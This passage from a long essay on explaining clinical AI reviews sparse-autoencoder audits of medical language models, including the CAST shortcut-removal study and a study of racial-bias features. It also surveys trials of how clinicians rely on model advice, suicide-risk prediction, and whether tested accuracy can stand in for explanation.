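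A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate them. From the row h it computes a much longer list z of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the row by adding up one fixed pattern per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original row h and the rebuilt row ĥ. The second is the sparsity term, where Ω(z) grows with the number or size of the active features and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the network could copy the row by using thousands of features at once, and nobody could read the result. If λ is too large, the network loses most of the information. A common design called TopK instead keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

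The training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so the features have numbers but no names. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a language model what those passages have in common.

### Removing shortcuts from a mortality model

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) applies this tool to shortcuts in clinical notes. Its method, CAST, predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital after intensive care. The study used 49,832 discharge notes from 39,705 patients, and fewer than 4% of the notes were followed by a death in that period.

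Discharge notes are full of section headings, standard sentences and placeholders for deleted names. This text does not describe the patient, but it might still predict death in one hospital's records. For example, a ward with its own template may have sicker patients. A model that has learned to predict death from the template could go wrong when the hospital redesigns its forms.

Mu and Chen started from two small models trained on clinical text, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer. They trained autoencoders on 200,000 notes, typically with 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active for any token. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google language model, then described each feature from the ten passages that most activated it and classified the feature as related or unrelated to 30-day mortality. Mu and Chen ran this labelling three times and counted a feature as a shortcut only if every run classified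 it as an artefact of formatting or of removing names and dates, with no bearing on death. About half of the features that any run flagged as artefacts met that standard.

CAST subtracts these features from each token's row and trains the later layers on what is left:

h̃_t = h_t − Σ_(j in shortcuts) z_(t,j) d_j

Here h_t is the row for token t, z_(t,j) is the activation of feature j at that token, and d_j is the feature's pattern. A separate formula estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction:

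A_j = Σ_t z_(t,j) (∇_t s · d_j)

The model's score for death, in log-odds, is s, and ∇_t s lists how fast s would rise with each number in the token's row. A_j is therefore an estimate of how far s would fall if feature j were removed. A positive A_j means the feature pushed the prediction towards death.

Suppose, to apply this to the outpatient's suicide-risk label, that her note has one token and its row is (2.3, 1.5). The feature "crisis template" has the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 2. "Past overdose" has the pattern (1, 0) and an activation of 1. Together they rebuild the row as (2.2, 1.6), which leaves a remainder of (0.1, −0.1). Let the score be 0.5 times the first number plus 0.25 times the second, minus 3. Then:

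A(template) = 2 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 1.0

A(overdose) = 1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0) = 0.5

The score starts at −1.475, a risk of about 19%. Subtracting the template feature leaves the row (1.1, −0.1), a score of −2.475 and a risk of about 8%. The score falls by exactly 1.0 because this toy model is a weighted sum. In a real network the slopes change as the row changes, so the attribution is only approximate.

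To check how accurate the estimates were, Mu and Chen removed about 180 features, one at a time, from each of 30 notes and compared the real change in the score with the estimated change. The rank correlation was 0.976, where 1 means an identical order. The estimated sizes were less accurate, with an average relative error of 0.38. The estimates are more closely tied to the model's computation than a written explanation is, and an auditor can rely on them to show which features mattered most in a note, but not precisely how much.

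The effect on prediction was modest. These are the AUCs for the TopK version:

| Model and layer | Ordinary training | Shortcut text deleted from notes | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |

CAST's gain over ordinary training was statistically significant in the first three rows. F1 improved more at the default cut-off of 50%, in one case from 0.176 to 0.279. But when each model used the cut-off that had worked best on separate validation notes, none of the F1 gains was significant. Deleting the visible shortcuts from the text worked almost as well as CAST in the first row, but not in the others. Performance got worse when Mu and Chen blocked an equal number of features labelled as related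 to mortality, so the labels are not arbitrary. All the notes come from one hospital, so the results don't show whether CAST helps a model handle another hospital's forms.

Shortcuts are also hard to tell apart from evidence. Several of the features that pushed most strongly against a prediction of death detect the entry "activity status: ambulatory - independent". This is a standard line on a discharge form, but it also records that the patient can walk unaided. The outpatient's template is similarly ambiguous, since the nurse may have chosen it because the patient seemed to be in crisis. Mu and Chen accept that features labelled as artefacts may carry valid clinical information and recommend that experts review the list before anyone uses the method in care.

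### Looking for race in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied ready-made autoencoders to two open Google models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They ran discharge summaries of Black and white patients through the models and looked for the features that best predicted a patient's recorded race, though only 4.3% of the notes mention it. The best feature in each model responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

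They then turned this feature up while the models processed summaries of hospital stays, and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race as a factor. The internal analysis therefore revealed an influence that the stated reasons left out. That influence may not be purely racial, because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and turning it up may lead the model to associate the patient with violence as well as race.

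Switching off the feature worked well in an artificial task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered the figure to 64%, and switching off the feature lowered it to 46%.

The method failed on tasks closer to clinical work, such as judging a patient's risk of a condition from her notes, or deciding whether someone in pain should get medication. The models scored Black and white versions of the same case differently, usually by a small amount. When Ahsan and Wallace switched off every feature they had identified as racial, seven in one model and nine in the other, the models' yes-or-no scores changed by at most 2.9%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of five tests and over-corrected in the fifth.

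They suspect that in realistic notes race is spread out and entangled with clinical concepts. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found something similar in a biomedical model, where information about gender was concentrated in certain layers and information about race was more distributed. This makes a reassuring audit hard to trust, because an auditor who examined only the race features would have found almost no effect in models that did treat the two groups differently.

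### Who checks the names

The names of features can be badly wrong. One Gemma feature was publicly described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but Ahsan and Wallace found that it responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. They had a language model rename the features based on clinical text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained the autoencoders themselves on medical questions and answers. These autoencoders explained 15–20% more of the variation in the model's activity on medical text than general-purpose ones did, and had features for conditions such as infectious mononucleosis.

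CAST's feature names also came from clinical notes, and some still look doubtful. The main list of concepts that push predictions towards death includes a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but the appendix describes the same feature as worsening symptoms in general. Its sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, and reads like the standard advice on when to call the surgeon. The feature with the highest positive score in the appendix detects a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is a healthy finding, and the main list leaves it out. No clinician checked the labels, which Mu and Chen acknowledge as a limitation.

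Researchers can also test a feature's name by checking whether it predicts which texts will activate the feature. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) scored feature descriptions this way in a system that retrieves medical documents. They report that the interpretations carried over to five medical collections they had not used for training.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 138 studies and proposes standards for such claims. It rates a name as weakly supported if the name rests only on selected passages that activate the feature, as CAST's names do. Support is better if the name predicts whether the feature will activate on new passages, and better still if it also rules out similar features.

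Automatic scores for feature names also need a comparison. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose patterns had to stay close to random starting values. Their features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for those of fully trained autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead, and in many settings the scores were similar to those for the trained model. A high score alone therefore does not show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

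### The remainder and the random seed

No autoencoder rebuilds the row exactly, and researchers call the missing part dark matter. O'Neill and his co-authors cite a test in which engineers inserted the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. CAST leaves the missing part in place so that clinical information the autoencoder missed can still reach the prediction. Shortcuts the autoencoder missed also reach the prediction, and no attribution score covers them.

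A good reconstruction can also use the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four designs each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. They missed mostly the rare features, so they could easily miss a template that a clinic seldom uses.

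Inactive features can mislead too. In what researchers call absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases that the general one should cover. A feature for overdoses might stay at zero in a note about a paracetamol overdose because a separate paracetamol feature already carries the information. If the psychiatrist checked the overdose feature, as anyone would, they would see no sign of the overdose.

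The list of features also depends on the random numbers used at the start of training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between runs for one large autoencoder, and that TopK designs were especially sensitive to these numbers. Features were more reproducible in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), where Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small older model. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run.

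The features that did not reappear mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation, formatting and fragments of words. CAST subtracts features of this kind, and Mu and Chen report results from a single random seed, so another run might well remove a different set. The effect on predictions could still be small, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features had little influence on them and, as a group, covered much the same part of the model's activity in every run. This instability matters more for a patient who wants to dispute a particular reason, because that reason might not appear in another run.

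Even a successful edit does not prove that a model normally works the way the edit suggests. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer through a pathway that had been inactive before they intervened. Ahsan and Wallace's experiment likewise shows that turning up a feature can change a judgement of belligerence, but it does not show whether that feature affected the judgement of a particular patient.

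### Better decisions, and who could make them

Researchers can find information inside a model and still be unable to use it to correct the model's mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, 400 messages and case descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or suicide risk. The model caught 65 of the hazardous cases. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. But amplifying the 20 autoencoder features most associated with hazards corrected none of the model's 79 misses.

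The autoencoder was a poor one, with about 1,455 features active per token. The 0.982 may also be inflated. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier could get 320 of the 400 cases right just by telling the two sources apart, so the one tested may have learned that shortcut.

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), by Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, reported more encouraging results. The researchers grouped hospital notes by the diagnosis codes that professional coders had assigned, and found matching features in all 11 open-weight models they tested. Strengthening the relevant patterns increased the Qwen models' correct diagnoses by 1.1 to 2.3 per hundred cases. Clinicians who did not know how the answers had been produced tended to prefer those with stronger activations, and did so 76% of the time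 where the gap in activation was largest.

A preference for an answer doesn't show that the answer leads to better decisions about patients. None of these experiments gave clinicians a list of internal features and measured whether they treated patients differently or better. Mu and Chen describe CAST as a research-stage framework and want clinicians to assess its audit trail before it goes into use.

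The methods also require access to the model's internals. A hospital that runs an open-weight model has that access, and the amount of computing is manageable. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each autoencoder, and Mu and Chen computed attributions for their whole test set in about six minutes. A clinic that sends its notes to a vendor's closed model depends on the vendor to do the analysis. Bouchacourt and Brison applied an autoencoder to a closed Google model, but Google exposes only the final row of numbers for each text, so the features describe the model's output and not the steps that led to it.

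The outpatient and her psychiatrist would need an engineer in any case. If the clinic hosts the model, the engineer could list the features with the highest attribution scores for her note. If a template feature ranked near the top, the clinic would have a reason to suspect the template, which it did not get from the written reasons. Rerunning the note on an ordinary template would then show whether the template had influenced the model, even if the feature is mislabeled. If no template feature appears, she learns much less, because the template's influence could still lie in the part of the computation that the features don't capture, or be spread over features with other names.

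## Acting on advice: when a clinician should rely on a model

The outpatient's psychiatrist cannot wait for an engineer, because the label contradicts the psychiatrist's note and someone at the clinic has to decide that morning whether to phone the patient. The argument's third premise is that people who lack reliable reasons cannot judge an output. If that is true, clinicians who see a model's reasons should be better at telling good advice from bad than those who see only the advice. Several research groups have tested this, mostly with written cases that have a known answer.

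### Adopting and resisting advice

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this, because a doctor who is right 70% of the time would gain 20 percentage points by copying a model that is right 90% of the time, without judging any of its advice. The informative cases are those where the doctor and the model disagree and one of them is right.

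Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used two rates for these cases:

adoption rate = wrong first answers changed to the model's right answer / all wrong first answers where the model was right

resistance rate = right first answers kept / all right first answers where the model was wrong

They call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, terms from earlier work by Schemmer and others. Perfect judgement would bring both to 100%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, produces high adoption and low resistance. A doctor who distrusts every computer has the opposite pattern.

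It also helps to add the share of good advice a doctor adopts to the share of bad advice the doctor resists. The total is 100% for anyone who follows good and bad advice equally often. Someone who decides by coin toss, for example, will adopt half of the good advice and resist half of the bad. Only a total above 100% suggests that a doctor is telling good advice from bad. Even then, the doctor may be relying on medical knowledge rather than anything the model displays, since people tend to hold more firmly to answers they know well.

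### Citations that seem to support the answer

In August 2026 Chanda and colleagues reported a test of CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for passages relevant to a multiple-choice question. A language model then picks an answer and cites passages to support it. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question without CORA. Then they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

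Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The two rates look balanced overall, but not when the decisions are grouped by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported the model:

| | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Total of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
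| A citation seemed to support the model | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 112% |
| No citation seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 126% |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 129% |

(The table accounts for 17 of the 23 abandoned answers. In the other six cases the model had agreed with the physician's right answer.)

When a citation seemed to support the model, physicians switched in 77% of the cases where they should have and in 65% of the cases where they should not have. If anything, they were worse at telling good advice from bad when they believed evidence supported it.

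Switching was still a reasonable bet. The model, not the physician, was right in 121 of the 144 cases with apparent support (84%) and 50 of the 75 without it (67%), so the physicians' impressions of the citations carried some information. But the counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians who copied every answer would have done better than these physicians did using their own judgment.

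Copying the model would have corrected all 171 errors and spoiled all 48 right answers, for a resistance rate of zero. A hospital that counted only correct diagnoses would prefer copying, which is awkward for anyone who wants doctors to check a model's work. But nobody there would catch the model's mistakes, and some patients would get the wrong treatment from doctors whose own diagnosis had been right.

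The difference between the first two rows is less certain than it looks. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing the answer, and those already half persuaded may have rated them generously. A subtle question could also produce both a tempting wrong answer and a passage that seems to support it. The resistance rates come from only 23 and 25 decisions, with 95% confidence intervals of 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%. Every physician saw citations, so the study cannot show how they would have reacted to the answers alone, or to simply being asked to think again.

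A reader can check a citation without knowing anything about the model, unlike the written reasons in the tests of faithfulness. A physician can read the cited passage and see whether it supports the answer, whether or not it influenced the answer. But Chanda and colleagues found that physicians could not do this reliably when a passage dealt with the right disease or drug but did not settle the question. For the outpatient, a guideline that lists past overdoses as a risk factor would be such a citation, because it is correct and on topic but does not show that she is in danger this month. Chanda and colleagues suggest that this kind of citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

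### Advice with planted errors

Because a good model makes few mistakes, some researchers deliberately add errors to its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in which Ihsan Qazi and others gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

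Three physicians who did not know which group each response came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the overall unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would mean a gap of about 23 points on the three cases with errors.

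The title attributes the gap to automation bias, but some of it may have arisen because one group got good advice on fewer cases. The comparison group had good advice on all six. A physician in the other group who spotted every error and ignored the bad advice would still have had to solve three cases alone. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the gap arose because bad advice made physicians do worse than they would have alone.

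An earlier American trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), did measure how clinicians performed alone. Its 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They assessed two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions, three of which were systematically biased. The Hospitalist reported that 226 clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions and 231 did not.

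One randomised study directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the unaided baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the harm. The model and its explanations were based on images, so the result may not carry over to written explanations.

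### Text that reads like reasoning

The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a language model. The others received GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the short answer.

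Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 make this doubtful:

| GPT-4's output | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

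Radiologists went along with a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer. These two formats differ most in the middle row, where radiologists accepted right diagnoses more readily with step-by-step reasoning, even though the reasoning was faulty. They reached the right answer, but not by checking the reasons. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different patients in different formats. Radiologists did much worse with the list of five, perhaps because it looked complete and discouraged them from thinking of a sixth possibility.

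Some of the gain also came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a short answer (75%). After adjusting for this difference, Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning. The advantage was not significant when they analysed only the cases on which GPT-4 did equally well in every format, but this excluded cases where its help may have mattered most.

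An image-based study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), likewise found that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with a model's predictions and explanations than with its predictions alone. The improvement was unrelated to their experience. Like the radiologists' overall scores, this result doesn't show whether the dermatologists used better judgement or were more willing to agree with a model that is usually right.

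*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why reasoning text might lead readers to agree with a model. A chain of thought contains phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which make the model look like someone who has thought about the case. That alone is no reason to defer to it, since people often disagree with others who have thought about a case. To defer, readers must also believe that the model knows more than they do. The paper cites a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

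Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that reasoning text does not necessarily increase deference. They still want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. The radiologists' results don't support advice that broad, because those who read step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses no more often than those who read a short answer.

None of these experiments compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. They show how clinicians respond to plausible reasons, but the premise is about reliable ones. Reliable reasons might work better, but Lack and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation of a wrong answer will not necessarily lead anyone to reject the answer. A psychiatrist who learned that the crisis template had caused the label would probably discount the label. But if the explanation correctly reported that the model had relied on the old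 overdose, the psychiatrist would still have to decide whether the model had given the overdose too much weight.

### Lay readers and expert readers

Clinicians can check a model's reasons against what they already know, which most patients cannot do. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied both clinicians and members of the public. They asked 623 members of the public whether moles in photographs were melanoma or harmless. An image model's prediction was right for 10 of every 12 photographs. Some participants saw only the prediction and a confidence figure. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a paragraph of reasons from the language model GPT-4V.

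The paragraph had the largest effect in both directions. When the prediction was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points with the paragraph and 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 and 14.6 points. The paragraph therefore added 4.8 points in good cases and cost 6.5 in bad ones. Over 12 photographs, this works out at:

(10 × 4.8 − 2 × 6.5) / 12 ≈ 2.9 points

Compared with the prediction alone, the paragraph did more good than harm because the model was right five times out of six. If its effects stayed the same size, it would do more harm than good once the model's accuracy fell below about 58%. The participants were mainly agreeing more often with a fairly good model, rather than learning to recognise melanoma.

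The paragraphs rarely described things that were not in the photograph. More often they applied real criteria to faint or ambiguous features, for example by stating that one half of a harmless mole did not match the other. A layperson can see that the mole is slightly lopsided and feel that they have checked the reasoning.

Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever type of explanation accompanied them, and the researchers concluded that expertise had protected the physicians. But without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen.

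Bad advice also misleads experts, who have more to lose from it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right, but fewer than half (45.5%) when they were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell further, from 79.7% to 19.8%, so experience offered substantial protection. As in the Pakistani trial, the comparison is with good advice and not with working alone, but the loss of good advice is unlikely to explain the inexperienced group's 60-point drop.

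Xu and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from a comparison with 320 medical students, since the students had the same task as the physicians and more of them counted as deferential. But the measure is crude, because it counts people as deferential if they got some answers right when the model was right and none when it was wrong. Students who ignored the model but did not know the harder diseases would also meet that definition.

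The physicians' first diagnoses improved most with a bare prediction, by about 26 points, and least with the paragraph of reasons, by about 18, though the difference could be due to chance. Physicians who read the paragraphs also had confidence that tracked their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without any AI. This could matter a good deal, since a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague.

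Physicians were also less resistant when they saw the model's view before forming their own. When the model gave paragraphs of reasons, the share of fully deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher in this order. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early and did little once they had formed a hypothesis. Both findings may be true, since doctors who are easier to influence are more likely to follow both good and bad advice.

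The outpatient's psychiatrist wrote the note before seeing the model's label, the order Xu and colleagues prefer. At next month's visit, the label will already be on the screen when the psychiatrist starts writing.

Clinicians may defer to models less at work than they do in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the two sets of notes, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot. But physicians who ignored the chatbot would also have written similar notes, so the result does not show that they relied on it appropriately.

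### A warning in place of a reason

If explanations do little to help clinicians spot bad advice, a simple warning might help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating with a traffic light for each case.

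Three language models from different families supplied the ratings, and the software averaged them. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green that it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 80% and 50%, the average is 75% and the light is red.

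The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians earned credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, as well as for the final answer. The benefit may be small, as the interval shows, and it may come from the traffic light, the general accuracy figure or both.

The planted errors may also have made the task easier for the traffic light. When a researcher inserts a mistake into ChatGPT's advice, three other models have a good chance of detecting it. They are less likely to detect a mistake they would make themselves, and models trained on similar text can share mistakes. If all four models had learned to associate the crisis template with suicide, the outpatient's label would get a green light.

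Still, the trial counts against a strict reading of the premise. The physicians judged the cases better with a red light that neither gave a reason for doubting a recommendation nor explained how ChatGPT produced it, presumably because they knew where to look harder and had the training to do so. The clinicians in the other experiments also used their own knowledge to reject a good deal of wrong advice. Clinicians can therefore judge a model's output without reasons from the model, at least when they can examine the case independently.

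### Why the risk is high, and what would lower it

In the experiments, the advice is a diagnosis that is either right or wrong. A suicide-risk label is harder to judge. If 8 in 100 patients with the outpatient's label attempt suicide, she may well be one of the 92 who do not, and the label would still be accurate. If weekly visits prevent an attempt, the label will look like a false alarm. Her psychiatrist also needs to know more than whether to believe the label.

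The Dutch clinicians in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* faced a similar label. The model, developed using records from 5,044 patients, was meant to predict suicide incidents within a month among hospital patients with severe mental illness. Most of its inputs were entries such as age, diagnosis and number of admissions, but the developers also ran language software over the free text of clinicians' daily reports on each patient to measure how positive or negative the wording was. Many small decision trees then combined this sentiment score with the other entries.

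The developers had first hoped to find unregistered suicide attempts in the reports. They gave up because the reports contained phrases like "not feeling suicidal" and because standard templates included a question about suicidal thoughts, so the topic appeared even in reports on patients who had expressed none. The same two problems make the outpatient's label suspect. Sentiment worked better, since reports on patients with suicide incidents were more negative than those on other patients, particularly the most recent reports.

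The clinicians wanted reasons for a raised score so they could trust the model, account for their decisions and plan treatment. The developers summed up the request as "alarm, for this reason". The researchers themselves added that clinicians need to know which factors they can change and which interventions would probably reduce the risk. The researchers heard the clinicians' views through the developers, and the model was not yet in use, so nobody knows whether such reasons would have improved care.

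Other interviews suggest that clinicians want practical guidance more than technical detail. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed conversations with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts talked about technical features and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output in their existing work. The clinicians also reported having little support when a system was uncertain or wrong.

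For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched psychologists at a Danish online clinic try out a model that suggests which of four treatments suits a patient. The psychologists valued a display of the model's uncertainty and a list of factors for and against each suggestion, which resembled their own way of thinking. They said they would trust the model for low-risk tasks such as screening before an interview, and they wanted ongoing data on its performance. These are reports of what clinicians find helpful, and the experiments above show that people can find an explanation helpful and still make a mistake by following it.

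A list of contributing factors could mislead the Dutch clinicians even if it were perfectly faithful. It would give reasons for the prediction, meaning facts that moved the score. A reason for treatment is a fact about what would happen to the patient if someone intervened. Statisticians mark the difference with the word "do":

P(attempt | negative reports) and P(attempt | do(negative reports))

The expression on the left is the risk among patients whose reports are negative. The expression on the right is the risk if someone made the reports negative and changed nothing else. Negative reports predict suicide attempts because clinicians write them about patients who are doing badly. If the hospital told its nurses to write more cheerfully, the scores would fall but the patients would be no safer.

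Clinicians could make the same mistake with some of the Dutch model's other factors. The developers had no record of how well patients got on with their therapists, so they used the number of primary practitioners during the hospital stay instead. A clinician who saw "therapeutic relationship" on a list of reasons might try to repair a relationship that was never poor. The patient may have moved between wards several times because she was so ill.

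The outpatient's old overdose, cited in the explanation, may be a good reason for the prediction, but nobody can change it. Her poor sleep is treatable, and her psychiatrist could sensibly treat it whether or not the model took it into account. If the template caused the label, it is the true reason for the prediction, but it does not justify any treatment. So an unfaithful explanation could lead to useful care, while a faithful one would mainly give the psychiatrist reason to discount the label.

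How much the psychiatrist needs to know depends on the action. In the Dutch project, clinical experts refused to let the model decide which patients should complete the standard suicide questionnaire. They accepted a more modest use, in which a drop in sentiment would prompt the clinician to give the questionnaire to a patient who had not completed one recently. Such a prompt needs little explanation, because a false alarm takes only some time and the clinician learns about the risk from the patient.

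The phone call to the outpatient can be justified in much the same way. If the label is right often enough, calling her makes sense even though nobody can say why the model produced it. To change her medication, the psychiatrist would have to form a view of what is making her worse by talking to her, and find evidence from clinical trials that the new drug helps patients like her. Even a complete account of the model's computation would not provide either of these.

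## Whether tested accuracy can replace explanation

The case for phoning the outpatient rests on how often the label is right, not on how the model produced it. If a track record can justify a phone call, it may justify many other actions. The argument's fourth premise would then be false, because testing would take the place of reasons. Supporters of this view point out that medicine has often used effective methods before anyone could explain why they worked.

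### Treatments that nobody can explain

The outpatient may well be taking a drug whose mechanism is uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, collect the usual examples: lithium, electroconvulsive therapy, the antidepressants known as SSRIs, and aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They are replying to the philosopher Alex John London, whose argument from 2019 runs roughly like this:

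1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy, so doctors often rely on treatments and judgements that nobody can fully explain.
2. Where theory is weak, a trial is better evidence than an explanation.
3. Researchers can measure a model's accuracy without understanding the model.
4. A less accurate model costs patients missed diagnoses and needless tests.

Hospitals should prefer the more accurate model for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, unless there is evidence that a model that is easier to interpret would benefit patients in some other way.

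London supports the second premise with a case from surgery. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. The theory seemed plausible, and many women had the larger operation before trials disproved it.

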